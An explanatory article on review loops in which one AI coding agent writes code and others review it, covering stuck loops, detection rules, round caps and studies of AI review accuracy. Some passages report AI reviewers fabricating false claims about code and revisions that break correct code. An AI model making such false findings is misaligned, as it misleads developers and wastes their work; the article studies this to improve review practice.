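# When AI coding agents should challenge review feedback, and who settles the dispute

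## What is a review loop between AI coding agents?

In a review loop, one AI agent writes code, one or more other agents read it and report problems, and the first agent revises the code until the others have no serious objections. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that can open and edit files, run commands and read the results, as well as answer questions. Review loops are modeled on code review, in which programmers read one another's work before it goes into a shared product. OpenAI, among others, uses them in its own engineering. Human authors may argue with the people who review their code, and many teams have written down what happens when they do, but the simplest review loops have no rule for disagreements.

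### From a diff to a merge

Programmers keep a product's source code in a shared store called a repository, and a version control system such as Git records every change to it. Someone who wants to change the product works on a separate copy. The diff is a line-by-line comparison of that copy with the shared version, with removed and added lines marked. When the work seems ready, its author opens a pull request on a platform such as GitHub, asking the team to accept the change into the shared code. The pull request has its own page, which shows the diff, the discussion and the results of automated checks. The last step is the merge, which makes the change part of the shared version. Other people's work then begins to depend on it.

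Many of the automated checks come from the test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the product on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Teams often refuse to merge a change while any test fails. A change can pass every test and still be wrong, because the suite covers only the cases somebody wrote tests for, which is one reason people still read code as well as run it.

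*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review back to 1976, when Michael Fagan introduced formal inspections with assigned roles, checklists and a meeting. Open-source projects such as Linux and Apache moved the discussion to mailing lists because their contributors could not meet, and GitHub popularised the pull request after its launch in 2008. The paper cites research showing that AI assistants speed up individual coding tasks by more than 50%, but that AI-generated contributions need more passes of review than human-written ones. Having agents do some of the reviewing is an obvious response.

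### The loop, step by step

The agent that writes the code and revises it after review is the implementer. An agent that reads the change and reports problems is a reviewer, and each problem it reports is a finding, or comment. A blocking finding is one that somebody must settle before the merge. A nit is a minor comment, usually on style or taste, that need not hold anything up. One pass of review followed by one revision makes a round, and most loops have a round cap, a fixed maximum after which they stop in whatever state they have reached. With these terms the whole procedure fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

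```
change = implementer.write(task)
rounds = 0

repeat:
    findings = reviewer.review(change)
    if no finding in findings is blocking:
        stop: converged, ready to merge
    if rounds == ROUND_CAP:
        stop: cap reached, not settled
    change = implementer.revise(change, findings)
    rounds = rounds + 1
```

The loop converges when it ends because no blocking finding remains, which happens only at the first of the two stop lines. That line's condition depends only on the reviewer's output, so a single false blocking finding keeps the loop going just as a true one would. The reviewer can therefore veto the change, and if the loop pools findings from several reviewers, each of them can.

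The implementer has no comparable power. After a review it can only revise, and the revision step returns only code. It could in effect refuse a change by returning the code unchanged, but it has no way to explain why. The next review starts from the same diff, so the reviewer can raise the same objection again. If this continues until the round cap, the loop ends with the disagreement unresolved.

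The technology doesn't require this design. A language model can write a reasoned reply as easily as it can edit a file, but the team has to add a line that passes the reply to the reviewer. If the implementer's instructions tell it to address all findings and mention no alternative, it is required to comply and has no stated right to disagree.

### Two rounds on one small change

An invented example makes the consequence easier to see. An online shop wants a new delivery rule: orders of 50 euros or more ship free, and all others pay 5 euros. The implementer writes this function, together with two tests, one for an order of 20 euros and one for an order of 80:

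```
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Both tests pass. In the first round, the reviewer reports two findings. The blocking one is that an order of exactly 50 euros is charged the fee, although the rule exempts it. The other is a nit, a suggestion to rename `total` to `order_total` for clarity. The implementer replaces `>` with `>=`, adds a test for an order of exactly 50 euros and reruns the tests. It keeps the name `total` because the rest of the shop's code uses it for the same quantity.

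In the second round, the reviewer reads the revised diff afresh and finds that the bug is gone. It raises the variable's name again, but now marks the comment as blocking. This can happen because a language model may rate the same comment differently on two readings. The implementer has a good reason to keep the old name but no way to tell the reviewer, so it renames the variable and edits two other files that refer to it. A final review finds no blocking issues, and the loop converges.

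The first round made the product correct, but the second made one function inconsistent with the surrounding code and enlarged the diff from one file to three. Both rounds look the same in the loop's log, where a blocking finding is followed by a revision and the finding then disappears.

### How human teams handle the same conflict

Human developers also commonly disagree over review comments, and the best-known public rules for handling this come from Google. Under its *Code Review Developer Guide*, human reviewers should favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the codebase, even if it is not perfect and they still have suggestions. The loop in the pseudocode instead ends when the reviewer has no blocking objections left. Google's standard never justifies merging a change that makes the codebase worse, except in an emergency, and it lets reviewers reject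 a well-designed feature that does not belong in the system. The guide is now read-only because Google archived its repository on 21 November 2025, according to the website gu-log (2026).

When an author and a reviewer disagree over a particular comment, Google ranks technical facts and data above opinions and personal preferences. On style, its written style guide is the final authority. If the guide has no rule, the code should match the existing code, and if there is no existing style to match, the author's choice stands. Design questions are seldom purely matters of taste, so engineering principles should decide them, but an author who can show that several designs are equally valid gets to choose among them. Under these rules, the human reviewer in the shipping example would win the dispute over the 50-euro order, because the delivery rule is a fact that anyone can check against the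 code. The author would win on the variable name, assuming the style guide has no rule about it, because `total` matches the surrounding code.

Severity labels are a second way to keep small comments from holding up a merge. Google's *How to write code review comments* recommends "Nit" for minor points, "Optional" for ideas that may be good but aren't required, and "FYI" for remarks that call for no action in the present change. Without labels, authors may take every comment as mandatory. Google's definitions of a nit differ slightly. One page describes it as something the author technically should do, while the main guide describes it as a point of polish the author could choose to ignore. People can cope with the difference, but it could lead to different behaviour in an implementer that follows instructions literally. Other teams use a public scheme called Conventional Comments, which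 has more labels and treats some of them, such as "note", as always non-blocking.

Authors also have an explicit right to disagree with reviewers. Google's *How to handle reviewer comments* tells authors to ask first, "Is the reviewer correct?" If an author cannot tell, the human reviewer should clarify the comment. An author who has thought about it and still prefers the original code may reply with an explanation of why it is better, since the author may know something about the users or the codebase that the reviewer does not. If a human reviewer does not understand a piece of code, the author should normally make the code clearer rather than only explain it in the discussion, because later readers will have the same difficulty.

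The code review chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes the same right as part of the daily routine. Authors treat each comment as a to-do item that they must address but need not accept without question. If they disagree, they explain why, and they don't mark the comment as resolved until both sides have had a chance to offer alternatives. Chromium, the open-source browser project, gives its contributors three options in *Respectful Changes*. They can adopt a suggestion at once, defer it to a later change with a bug number attached, or push back with additional information. The implementer in the pseudocode can only adopt suggestions.

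Some of Google's habits also keep the number of rounds down. By default, a change needs approval from only one other engineer. Code owners and experts in the programming language must sometimes approve it too, but one person can often fill all of these roles. Google found that the first approval matters most and that additional reviewers soon take more effort than they are worth. Many engineers also approve a change while leaving comments, trusting the author to address them and merge without another round. A loop that requires every reviewer to come back with no blocking findings gives up both habits, so it can take more rounds.

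When an author and a human reviewer still cannot agree in the comments, Google recommends a meeting or a video call, with the outcome recorded on the change for future readers. If that fails, they usually escalate to a wider team discussion, a technical lead, a maintainer of the code or an engineering manager. A change should not sit idle because two people cannot agree. Chromium's *Respectful Code Reviews* recommends the same kind of conversation, most strongly when two human reviewers disagree, because a bad change usually means that one party has information the other lacks. For the team behind the tidyverse, a family of packages for the R programming language, escalation often means that a third team member reviews the disputed review comments, according to Tidyverse's *Handling pushback*.

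Google has a precedent for reviewing code that no human wrote. Some of its changes come from programs that edit the whole codebase at once, and human reviewers of these changes should raise only concerns specific to their own code. Individual teams can't veto the process that generates the edits. A reviewer who doubts that process takes the matter to an oversight group. Google explains that unrelated questions on even a small percentage of changes would swamp the person running the tool. Unlike that person, an implementer can answer any number of comments, but limiting what a comment may demand and naming a group to hear other objections would also suit a review loop.

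### How common AI review of AI code is

Few organisations have carried rules of this kind over to code that agents write. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reported in November on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed all the questions. 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations have clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, while 42% reported inconsistently applied guidelines and another 42% said each team decides.

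CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in the finding that review is a bottleneck, which 45% of respondents endorsed. The percentages are best read as rough magnitudes. They also do not measure how many teams run a loop like the one above with nobody watching, but 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before the merge, and 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. How closely those humans read is less certain, since 58% said that they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. When LeadDev asked who answers for a change that one agent writes, another agent reviews and an automated system merges, 48% said the person who requested the change and 14% said the person who approved it.

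Other counts point to fast growth, although each measures something slightly different. In a different 2026 report by LeadDev, 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% the year before. GitHub figures cited in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) show that its Copilot review tool has done over 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that more than one in five reviews on the platform involve an agent. However, GitHub sells that tool, and a review that involves an agent may be of code a person wrote.

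A team that lets AI agents review other agents' code can handle a disputed finding in one of three ways. In negotiation, the implementer and the reviewer exchange reasons and evidence until one of them concedes, much as Google asks the author and human reviewer to seek consensus. The team can instead give the dispute to a manager agent, another AI agent with authority to keep, drop or rank findings and to end the loop. This role is close to that of the third team member in the tidyverse rules. In escalation, the dispute goes to a human who has the authority to decide it.

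## How do review loops get stuck, and how can a loop detect it?

A loop has to detect a dispute before anyone can settle it, but the loop in the pseudocode keeps no record of what reviewers asked for in earlier rounds. Published accounts of stuck loops point to four causes: contradictory requirements, reviewers who agree on a problem but not on how to fix it, new nits in every round, and fixes that create new faults. Each cause shows up differently in the loop's history, so a rule that detects one can miss another.

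### Requirements that contradict each other

If two requirements contradict each other, no version of the code will pass review. The implementer satisfies one, the reviewer reports that the code violates the other, and the next revision satisfies the second but violates the first. Bondarchuk describes such a loop in *I Let Agents Write My Code*, in a pipeline he built. OpenAI's Codex wrote the code and GitHub's Copilot reviewed it. Anthropic's Claude, the manager agent, decided after each review whether to send the code back, submit it or call him.

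Two sections of Bondarchuk's specification, one on the feature's behaviour and one on the system's architecture, put the same piece of logic in different places. Codex followed the behaviour section and made change A. The reviewer objected that this violated the architecture, so Codex made change B. The reviewer then objected that the required behaviour was missing, and Codex made change A again. Bondarchuk watched four iterations before he understood what was happening. Each finding was correct according to the section it cited, so more accurate findings would not have ended the loop.

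Bondarchuk added another model call, a "stuck detector", which runs after each review from the second iteration on. It reads all the earlier findings and the diffs that followed them, then reports whether the loop is making progress or cycling and describes any contradiction. In this case, it identified a likely inconsistency between sections 1 and 3 of the specification. Bondarchuk corrected the text in two minutes, and the next attempt succeeded. This is one developer's account of one failure, and it gives no rate of false alarms.

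### Agreement on the problem but not on the remedy

*When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, by the security vendor Contrast Security, is the fullest public account of a stuck loop. It follows a single run in which the task was to make it safer to change the email address on a user account. Users would confirm their password, the system would send a token to the old address, and the new address would take effect only if the user presented the token within 24 hours. The implementer built this flow correctly but left in place an older endpoint (an address at which the application accepts requests) that immediately applied changes to any field of a user record, including the email. A request to the old endpoint bypassed the new confirmation.

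In the first review, the security reviewer reported the bypass as a single blocking finding. The implementer made the old endpoint return a 422 error for every request that contained an email field. That broke existing callers, because they sent back the whole user record whenever they updated any part of it. The implementer fixed the callers in the second round, but four reviewers (security, access control, architecture and code quality) then reported the bypass again, and there were now seven blocking findings. After a third round and about half an hour of agent time in total, the loop reached its cap and exited with 37 findings, 7 of them blocking, and the bypass still open.

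All the reviewers agreed that the bypass was real, but their findings contained three different instructions for handling email updates on the old endpoint. One was to "reject" them, which returns an error to the caller. Another was to "strip" the email field from the request and process the rest. The third was to "ignore" the email, which means processing the request but skipping the step that assigns the email. The implementer received the findings as a flat list, which did not show that they concerned the same fault or which remedy took priority.

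Two of the three wordings, stripping and ignoring, look the same to a caller, since in both cases the request succeeds and the email stays as it was. Either would have closed the bypass without breaking the callers. The implementer first tried the third, rejection, which conflicts with both. A manager agent that merged the findings and chose one remedy might have ended the loop in the second round. Contrast Security's deeper explanation is that the old endpoint had to behave consistently with a confirmation flow elsewhere in the code, which is hard for an agent that revises one file at a time. A single run cannot show how much each factor contributed. The company says that most runs in its wider set of experiments converge, but it gives no number.

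### A fresh supply of nits

A reviewer told to find problems can nearly always find another one. *The Infinite Bug Factory* (2026), a blog essay, illustrates this with a short, correct JavaScript function that fetches a user's data. The reviewer first asks for code that catches network failures. The revised function logs each failure and passes it on to the caller. The reviewer then objects that the caller may log the same failure again, and suggests removing the log line. Both comments are defensible, and neither reports a bug. The essay argues that models learn in training to list problems because human raters prefer reviews that do. That is plausible, but the essay cites no study that tested it.

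Nits keep a loop going only if something treats them as blocking. In Bondarchuk's pipeline, the manager agent had instructions to send code back if the review contained any issue. Working code went through two or three extra cycles of 8 to 10 minutes each over variable names and blank lines. The diff after the fourth iteration matched the diff after the first except for one renamed variable and one blank line. The reviewer was already labelling its findings by severity, so Bondarchuk told the manager agent to send code back only for critical and high-severity findings and to record nits in the pull request's description. He says the number of cycles dropped immediately, but gives no figures. *Review Loop*, a set of instructions for coding agents, has a similar rule that "MUST" findings hold up the merge and "SUGGEST" findings never do. Rules like these depend on the reviewer labelling the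 same issue consistently. In the shipping example, the comment about `total` was a nit in one round and blocking in the next.

There is some evidence that nits can run out. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 rework 230 Java snippets for readability five times in a row. The early passes renamed variables and split up methods, and the later ones changed much less. However, prompts that focused on naming could lead the model to change names back and forth. The same model both judged and rewrote the code, so it could settle on a version that matched its own preferences. When the reviewer and implementer are separate, there may be no version that satisfies both.

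Some findings that first appear in a late round are more than nits. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested AI reviewers on real code changes with known problems, and the same model found only 27 of those problems in all five of its runs. A reviewer can therefore miss a real bug twice and report it in the third round. Merging the reports from several runs on the same change improved the results, and doing this in the first round would also catch some of the late findings earlier.

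A review loop can get stuck when the answer to a reviewer's question is in a file the reviewer cannot open, because editing the diff will not help. *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* (2026) is a developer's account of a reviewer that, for security reasons, could read only the diff. The reviewer raised every concern it could not rule out, and on larger changes it kept requesting revisions until the loop hit its iteration limit and called the developer.

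### Fixes that create new faults

Every revision is new code and can introduce new problems. A user of ralphex, an open-source review tool, gives an example in the GitHub discussion *Multi-agent review loop*. A reviewer found that a check on mounted disks failed to filter out unmounted paths. The fix could produce an empty list of paths, which the code did not guard against. After the implementer added a guard, the function's written description no longer matched what it did. The user suggested telling the implementer to consider side effects before finishing a fix, but the tool's maintainer replied that fixing and reviewing again is how the process should work. The maintainer has a point in this case, since every finding was valid and the loop converged after four iterations.

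A chain turns into a cycle when a fix restores an earlier fault. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had models repeatedly search for and fix bugs in short C++ programs, 40 for each of 20 programming problems. In one run, the model changed a length calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. It had justified the first edit with an argument for the expression it removed. Cycles were much more common when the model made one small edit at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. In runs that started from a correct program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, making small edits with no randomness in its output, broke correct code in 29% of rounds and repaired incorrect code in 6%. The model saw only the current code and no record of earlier rounds.

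Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, work out when another round does more harm than good. Let p be the probability that the current code is correct, α the chance that a revision repairs incorrect code and β the chance that it breaks correct code. The expected change in the probability of correctness is

(1 − p)α − pβ,

which is negative when p is greater than α/(α + β). With the two rates from the C++ experiment, 0.06 and 0.29, the threshold is about 0.17. Another round would then make things worse on average unless the code was very likely to be wrong already.

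Gao and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise 30 Python functions three times each, whether or not the code needed it. When the model received current test results, 82% of the versions were correct after the first revision but only 67% after the second, even though the share that had been correct at some point rose to 85%. A larger model in the same family broke 34 of 135 correct programs when it received a failure report about an earlier version, but only 4 of 135 when the report described the current one. A review finding that stays on the implementer's list after the fix could do similar damage. Both this study and the C++ one used models much weaker than today's best, so current agents may break much less code.

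The same thing happens, less often, when the findings come from a conventional program. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, analysed 5,968 attempts to write cloud configuration files, in which a security scanner's reports guided up to five rounds of repair. In 13.8% of attempts, a repair broke a check that had passed, or 3.3% if only unambiguous failures are counted. More than a third of the broken checks later passed again, usually in the next round. The study also reports that checks flipped back and forth in 28.5% of attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.8% because a check that flips back and forth must go from passing to failing.

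Running the code helps a loop recover from bad advice. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a reviewer's suggested correction introduced a new error. The program failed when another agent ran it, and the next iteration fixed the error.

### How false findings add up

A loop can also stall when the code is already correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) documents that AI reviewers sometimes reject correct code, and a simple model shows why adding reviewers makes this worse. Suppose each of k reviewers raises a false blocking finding with probability q in every round, and the loop converges only when none of them does. Correct code then passes a round with probability (1 − q)^k. It takes an average of 1/(1 − q)^k rounds to pass, and it fails three rounds in a row with probability (1 − (1 − q)^k)³. The table uses q = 0.3 only as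 an illustration.

| Reviewers (k) | Chance of passing a round | Average rounds until it passes | Chance of hitting a cap of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 44% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 17 | 84% |

The last column counts three reviews, but the pseudocode includes a fourth after the third revision, which would lower the figure for four reviewers from 44% to 33%.

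The model assumes that reviewers err independently, but language models on a panel do not. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones, because they tended to be wrong on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and using models from different families did not remove the shared errors. Neither panel reviewed code changes, but code reviewers probably share errors too. In the extreme case, four reviewers who always err together behave like one, so correct code passes a round with probability 0.70 instead of 0.24. The loop stalls less often, but the reviewers' agreement is also weaker evidence. All four may report a fault that isn't there because they share one mistake, and if one reviewer misses a real fault, the others probably will too.

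The model also assumes that each round is independent of the one before. Errors that persist between rounds have the opposite effect. If every reviewer repeats its first verdict, correct code passes the first review or never passes. With four reviewers, 76% of loops would then hit the cap, however high it is. Real reviewers probably fall between repeating themselves and judging the code afresh each round. The ralphex user describes a persistent error. Two reviewers marked the same pattern as critical in consecutive iterations, although the implementer had traced the code after the first report and dismissed the finding as a false positive with a detailed explanation. The maintainer replied that the tool already passes such explanations to the next review.

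Finally, in the model, correct code stays correct when the implementer revises it in response to false findings. The experiments on repeated fixing suggest that in practice some of it will break.

### What each detection rule misses

Some agent software has no effective limit on its loops. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 repositories for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. A round cap would prevent these faults and limit the cost of the calls. Their scanner, which reads source code without running it, excludes by design loops that only fail to make progress, and detecting those takes a different test.

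Contrast Security recommends handing the run to a human if the number of blocking findings has not fallen between the last two rounds. It also treats any finding raised in two consecutive rounds as a sign that the loop is not converging. *Review Pipelines & Feedback Loops*, a course page, suggests watching for repeated edits to the same lines. The next table applies these rules to three of the cases above. It assumes that each review in the specification case, and each of the first two reviews in the ralphex chain, produced one blocking finding.

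| Rule | Email-change run | Contradictory specification | ralphex chain of valid fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of three rounds | Stops after round three | Stops after round three | May stop it just before it converges |
| Blocking findings do not decrease | Fires at the second review | Fires at the second review | False alarm at the second review |
| Same finding in two consecutive reviews | Fires at the second review | Never fires | Correctly stays silent |
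| Same lines edited repeatedly | Probably fires in round two | Fires when change A returns | Possible false alarm |
| A model reads the history | Not tried | Reports the contradiction | Not tried |

Counting blocking findings is the easiest test of progress, but the count doesn't show which findings remain. It could fall from seven to five to three while the email bypass stayed open. The test also raises a false alarm when a reviewer finds a real bug it missed earlier.

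To detect a repeated finding, the loop has to recognise it even when the wording changes. A plain text comparison would not match "strip the email" with "ignore the email". The rule also misses the alternating objections in the specification case unless it compares each review with all the earlier ones. It cannot catch a stream of new nits at all. *Review Loop* has a related stop signal, a must-fix finding inside the previous round's fix. That signal would flag the ralphex chain early, although the chain ended well on its own.

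Watching for repeated edits misses a dispute that moves between files, and it can flag code that legitimately needs several passes. A stricter test compares each version of the code with every earlier version. Wang-Lin and colleagues used this test to end runs in which the model's output contained no randomness, because any repeat then guaranteed an endless cycle. With randomness, renaming one variable is enough to hide a repeat. Bondarchuk plans to check whether Codex produces the same diff twice, but the check would have to look back two iterations to catch his own loop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar check on an agent's actions, which detects identical tool calls within three repetitions. Its developers added it because counting iterations was too coarse to catch an agent that kept trying to read a nonexistent file.

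Random variation can also make a loop look finished when it is not. *AstroReview* (2025), a system in which AI agents review and revise telescope proposals, compares both the text and the review score against the previous round, because checking only one could stop the loop too early.

A model that reads the history can judge whether changing findings amount to progress, and it may be able to identify why they don't. Each check requires an extra model call, and the judgment can be wrong. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) limits these calls by using the model only after a simple rule has flagged a possible loop. The model then reads a digest that includes the agent's last 24 actions, with instructions to let the agent continue at any sign of progress. The digest leaves out the task's text and the contents of files. A model given only this digest could detect the alternation in Bondarchuk's loop but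 could not trace it to two sections of a specification.

A loop can also avoid the problem by accepting no new findings after the first review. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that translates physics into machine-checkable proofs. Its repair agent works through the open comments until none remain or it has done five iterations, and its revisions do not trigger a fresh review. This prevents new nits, but nobody looks for faults that the repairs introduce, so the approach suits projects with strong automated checks.

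### Why stopping at the cap is not convergence

Reaching the cap does not show whether the code is good. The email-change run ended with a serious hole in the code, while in the illustrative model some loops reach the cap with code that was correct throughout. A pipeline that records both approval and reaching the cap as "finished" will treat an unsettled change as an approved one. Contrast Security warns of this because the two exits look identical without extra instrumentation.

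The choice of cap can determine whether the final code works. Some of the cycles that Wang-Lin and colleagues recorded alternated between a correct and an incorrect version, so a cap of three would leave a different version than a cap of four.

For the same reason, the last version may not be the best. In one trial, Gao and colleagues had the loop keep the last version that passed a set of tests and reject any revision that failed them. No program that started out correct ended up broken, but the loop repaired fewer of the incorrect ones.

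A cap of about three rounds is still sensible. In the configuration study by Agyekum and Santos, the average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% by the third round, barely moved in the fourth and slipped in the fifth. When a loop reaches its cap, it should mark the change as unsettled, list the open findings and leave the decision to merge to a human.

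## How often is an AI reviewer's comment wrong or not worth acting on?

Developers act on between a sixth and three quarters of AI reviewers' comments, depending on the tool and on what researchers count as acting. They decline fewer comments for being plainly false than for other reasons. Most of the evidence comes from public repositories where people, rather than AI coding agents, responded to the AI reviewer. This evidence is useful because people can refuse a comment and often say why, while a coding agent told to address every finding leaves no record of refusals or reasons.

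### How developers respond

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit's AI reviewer in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. They kept only comments that had received a reply, which left 31,073 of 332,693. They sorted 297 of these by hand, and GPT-5.1 labelled the rest. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, referred 7.3% to a colleague for discussion and rejected 56.3%. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month.

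Developers judged 58% of the 17,500 comments they declined to be invalid, because they were false positives (43.3%), out of scope (10.0%) or redundant (4.7%). The other 42% were technically valid, but the developer had deliberately chosen a simpler design (23.7%) or preferred another style (18.3%). Of all the comments that got a reply, about 24% were false positives and another 32% were declined for other reasons.

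Other tools score better on a more lenient measure. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments in 341 Python repositories and counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread resolved on GitHub. Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The researchers also read 470 unresolved threads in which the pull request's author had replied. In 112 of them the developer defended an intentional design decision, and in 67 they said the comment was incorrect.

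The lowest adoption rate comes from the strictest measure, which covers only suggestions, meaning comments with replacement code that the code's author can commit directly. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. Part of the gap may arise because people save replacement code for cases in which they are confident. Human reviewers included it in only 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI reviewers.

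### Why a rejected comment need not be wrong

Developers can have good reason to reject an accurate comment. CodeRabbit once asked for error handling in a function that fetched data from a server, and the developer replied that they didn't intend to add any during the prototype phase. Developers can also be mistaken about their own code. The prompt that Lin and colleagues used to label reasons for rejection included the comment and the replies but not the diff, so "false positive" in their figures means that the developer said the comment was wrong.

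Their labelling rules also make rejection the default. A reply counts as acceptance only if it shows an intention to act, and as discussion only if it tags another person. If a developer asks CodeRabbit whether it is sure and then fixes the code without replying again, the comment counts as rejected.

Accepted comments can be wrong too. A developer may trust a false claim, or mark a thread as resolved just to clear it from the page. Adopted suggestions don't always improve the code either. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for human ones. The AI suggestions also slightly increased the code's complexity, while the human ones slightly reduced it. These differences are small, and a fix sometimes requires more code.

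| Study | What counts as success | Success rate | What the measure gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The reply shows an intention to act | 36.4% | Omits the nine in ten comments that got no reply |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8–72.9% | Includes threads closed without a fix and omits fixes in threads left open |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code is closer to the suggestion than to the original | 16.6% | Treats a different fix for the same problem as a failure |

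Counting every unresolved or unadopted comment as wrong would overstate how often AI reviewers are wrong. In 114 of the 470 unresolved threads that Cynthia and colleagues read, the developer had accepted the comment. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted and found that in 24.0% of cases someone had fixed the problem another way.

The effect of the missing replies on the CodeRabbit figures is harder to judge. Developers who agree with a comment can fix the code without replying, so the replies could overstate how often developers reject comments. But developers also dismiss comments silently. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply.

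### Precision, recall and OpenAI's choice

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are right, and recall is the share of the real problems that it reports. Suppose a change contains eight bugs and the reviewer posts ten comments, six of which each identify a different bug. Its precision is 6/10, or 60%, and its recall is 6/8, or 75%. If told to report only what it is sure of, the same reviewer might post five comments, four of them right. Precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 50%. The author of the change has three fewer false alarms to check, but the reviewer misses two more bugs.

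OpenAI made this trade deliberately for the reviewer in Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people bypass a noisy reviewer, and a reviewer that nobody uses catches no bugs. They want each finding to be worth more than it costs. With S for the cost that a correct finding saves, V for the cost of having a person verify it and F for the damage from a false alarm, the expected value of a finding is

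P(correct) × S − V − P(incorrect) × F.

This is positive when the probability that the finding is correct exceeds (V + F)/(S + F). If catching a bug saves an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more, the reviewer should comment whenever the finding is more than about 21% likely to be correct. If a correct finding saves only five minutes, as with many nits, the threshold is 100%, and the comment can at best save as much time as it takes to check. These numbers are invented, but they show why serious bugs and nits need different confidence thresholds.

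OpenAI takes the opposite approach when it trains models to write code. The automated checks may be over-sensitive, because catching mistakes matters more in training than avoiding false alarms. A review loop resembles training in that no person has to read each finding, but a false alarm in the loop can lead the implementer to change correct code, so F may be high even when V is close to zero.

According to OpenAI, pull request authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from its Codex reviewer. Nearly half the comments therefore lead to no change, even though the reviewer is tuned for precision. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive. OpenAI sells this product and has not published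 the underlying data, but the 52.7% is close to the 54.8% that Cynthia and colleagues measured for Codex in public repositories. Codex often helps make the changes, so some changes may reflect an agent's compliance more than a person's judgment.

### Comparing AI comments with human ones

The field studies provide little evidence about recall, because nobody knows which bugs the reviewers missed. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) estimates recall by treating human reviewers' comments as the list of problems to find. The benchmark contains 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source repositories, and Kumar tested eight models on 100 of them. Each model received the diff with a short summary, and two further conditions added some surrounding code or an outline of the tests. Kumar instructed each model to aim for four to six issues.

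A judge model, GPT-5.2, then gave each AI comment one of three labels. "Confirmed" means a human reviewer raised the same issue. "Plausible" means the comment is factually correct but no human reviewer made it. "Fabricated" means the comment is false or refers to code the model was not shown.

Given only the diff and summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that people had raised, although the abstract of Kumar's paper gives the lower figure as 15%. The average share of fabricated comments ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B. All eight models scored lower overall with the most context than with the least. Trębacz and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5, which caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code. One difference is that Kumar pasted fixed extracts into the prompt, while GPT-5 had tools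 to look things up.

A valid comment can lower a model's score in this benchmark because human reviews are incomplete. If an AI reviewer reports a real bug that every human reviewer overlooked, the judge should label the comment plausible, which avoids the penalty for fabrication. But the comment doesn't count toward recall, and it lowers the share of comments that are confirmed. If more than 70% of the model's comments are labeled plausible, the model receives a further penalty. A reviewer that finds bugs people miss could therefore score below one that repeats what people said.

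The judge can also be wrong. Its labels matched a blind application of the same rules in 83% of 30 cases, and a second judge model agreed with it on 79% of 127 comments. The eight models are well behind today's best, so current reviewers probably fabricate less often than these rates suggest.

### Five kinds of bad comment

The most serious kind of bad comment is a false claim about the code. For example, CodeRabbit warned that a page could keep loading results forever, which was wrong because the server decided whether there was another page to load. Lin and colleagues traced 43.4% of the false positives to misreading the code under review, 43.0% to misunderstanding the design or behavior of the whole system, and 10.3% to not seeing how other files worked. Rereading the diff might therefore expose many false claims, but at least as many require evidence from outside it.

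Some comments raise issues the team has already handled. One AI reviewer warned about an input problem even though the code checked for it four lines above. Others are out of scope, such as a warning about styling syntax on a pull request that only reorganised one component. Others are matters of taste. CodeRabbit offered to condense a list of explicit test checks into a loop, and the developer replied that the list was readable as it stood.

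The fifth kind comes from missing project knowledge. The reviewer may describe the code accurately but not know that the behaviour is intentional or that the team has accepted a shortcut. This kind overlaps with the others because missing knowledge also causes false claims. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers said that incorrect AI feedback can result from missing implicit project knowledge, and 28% blamed code or documentation outside the pull request.

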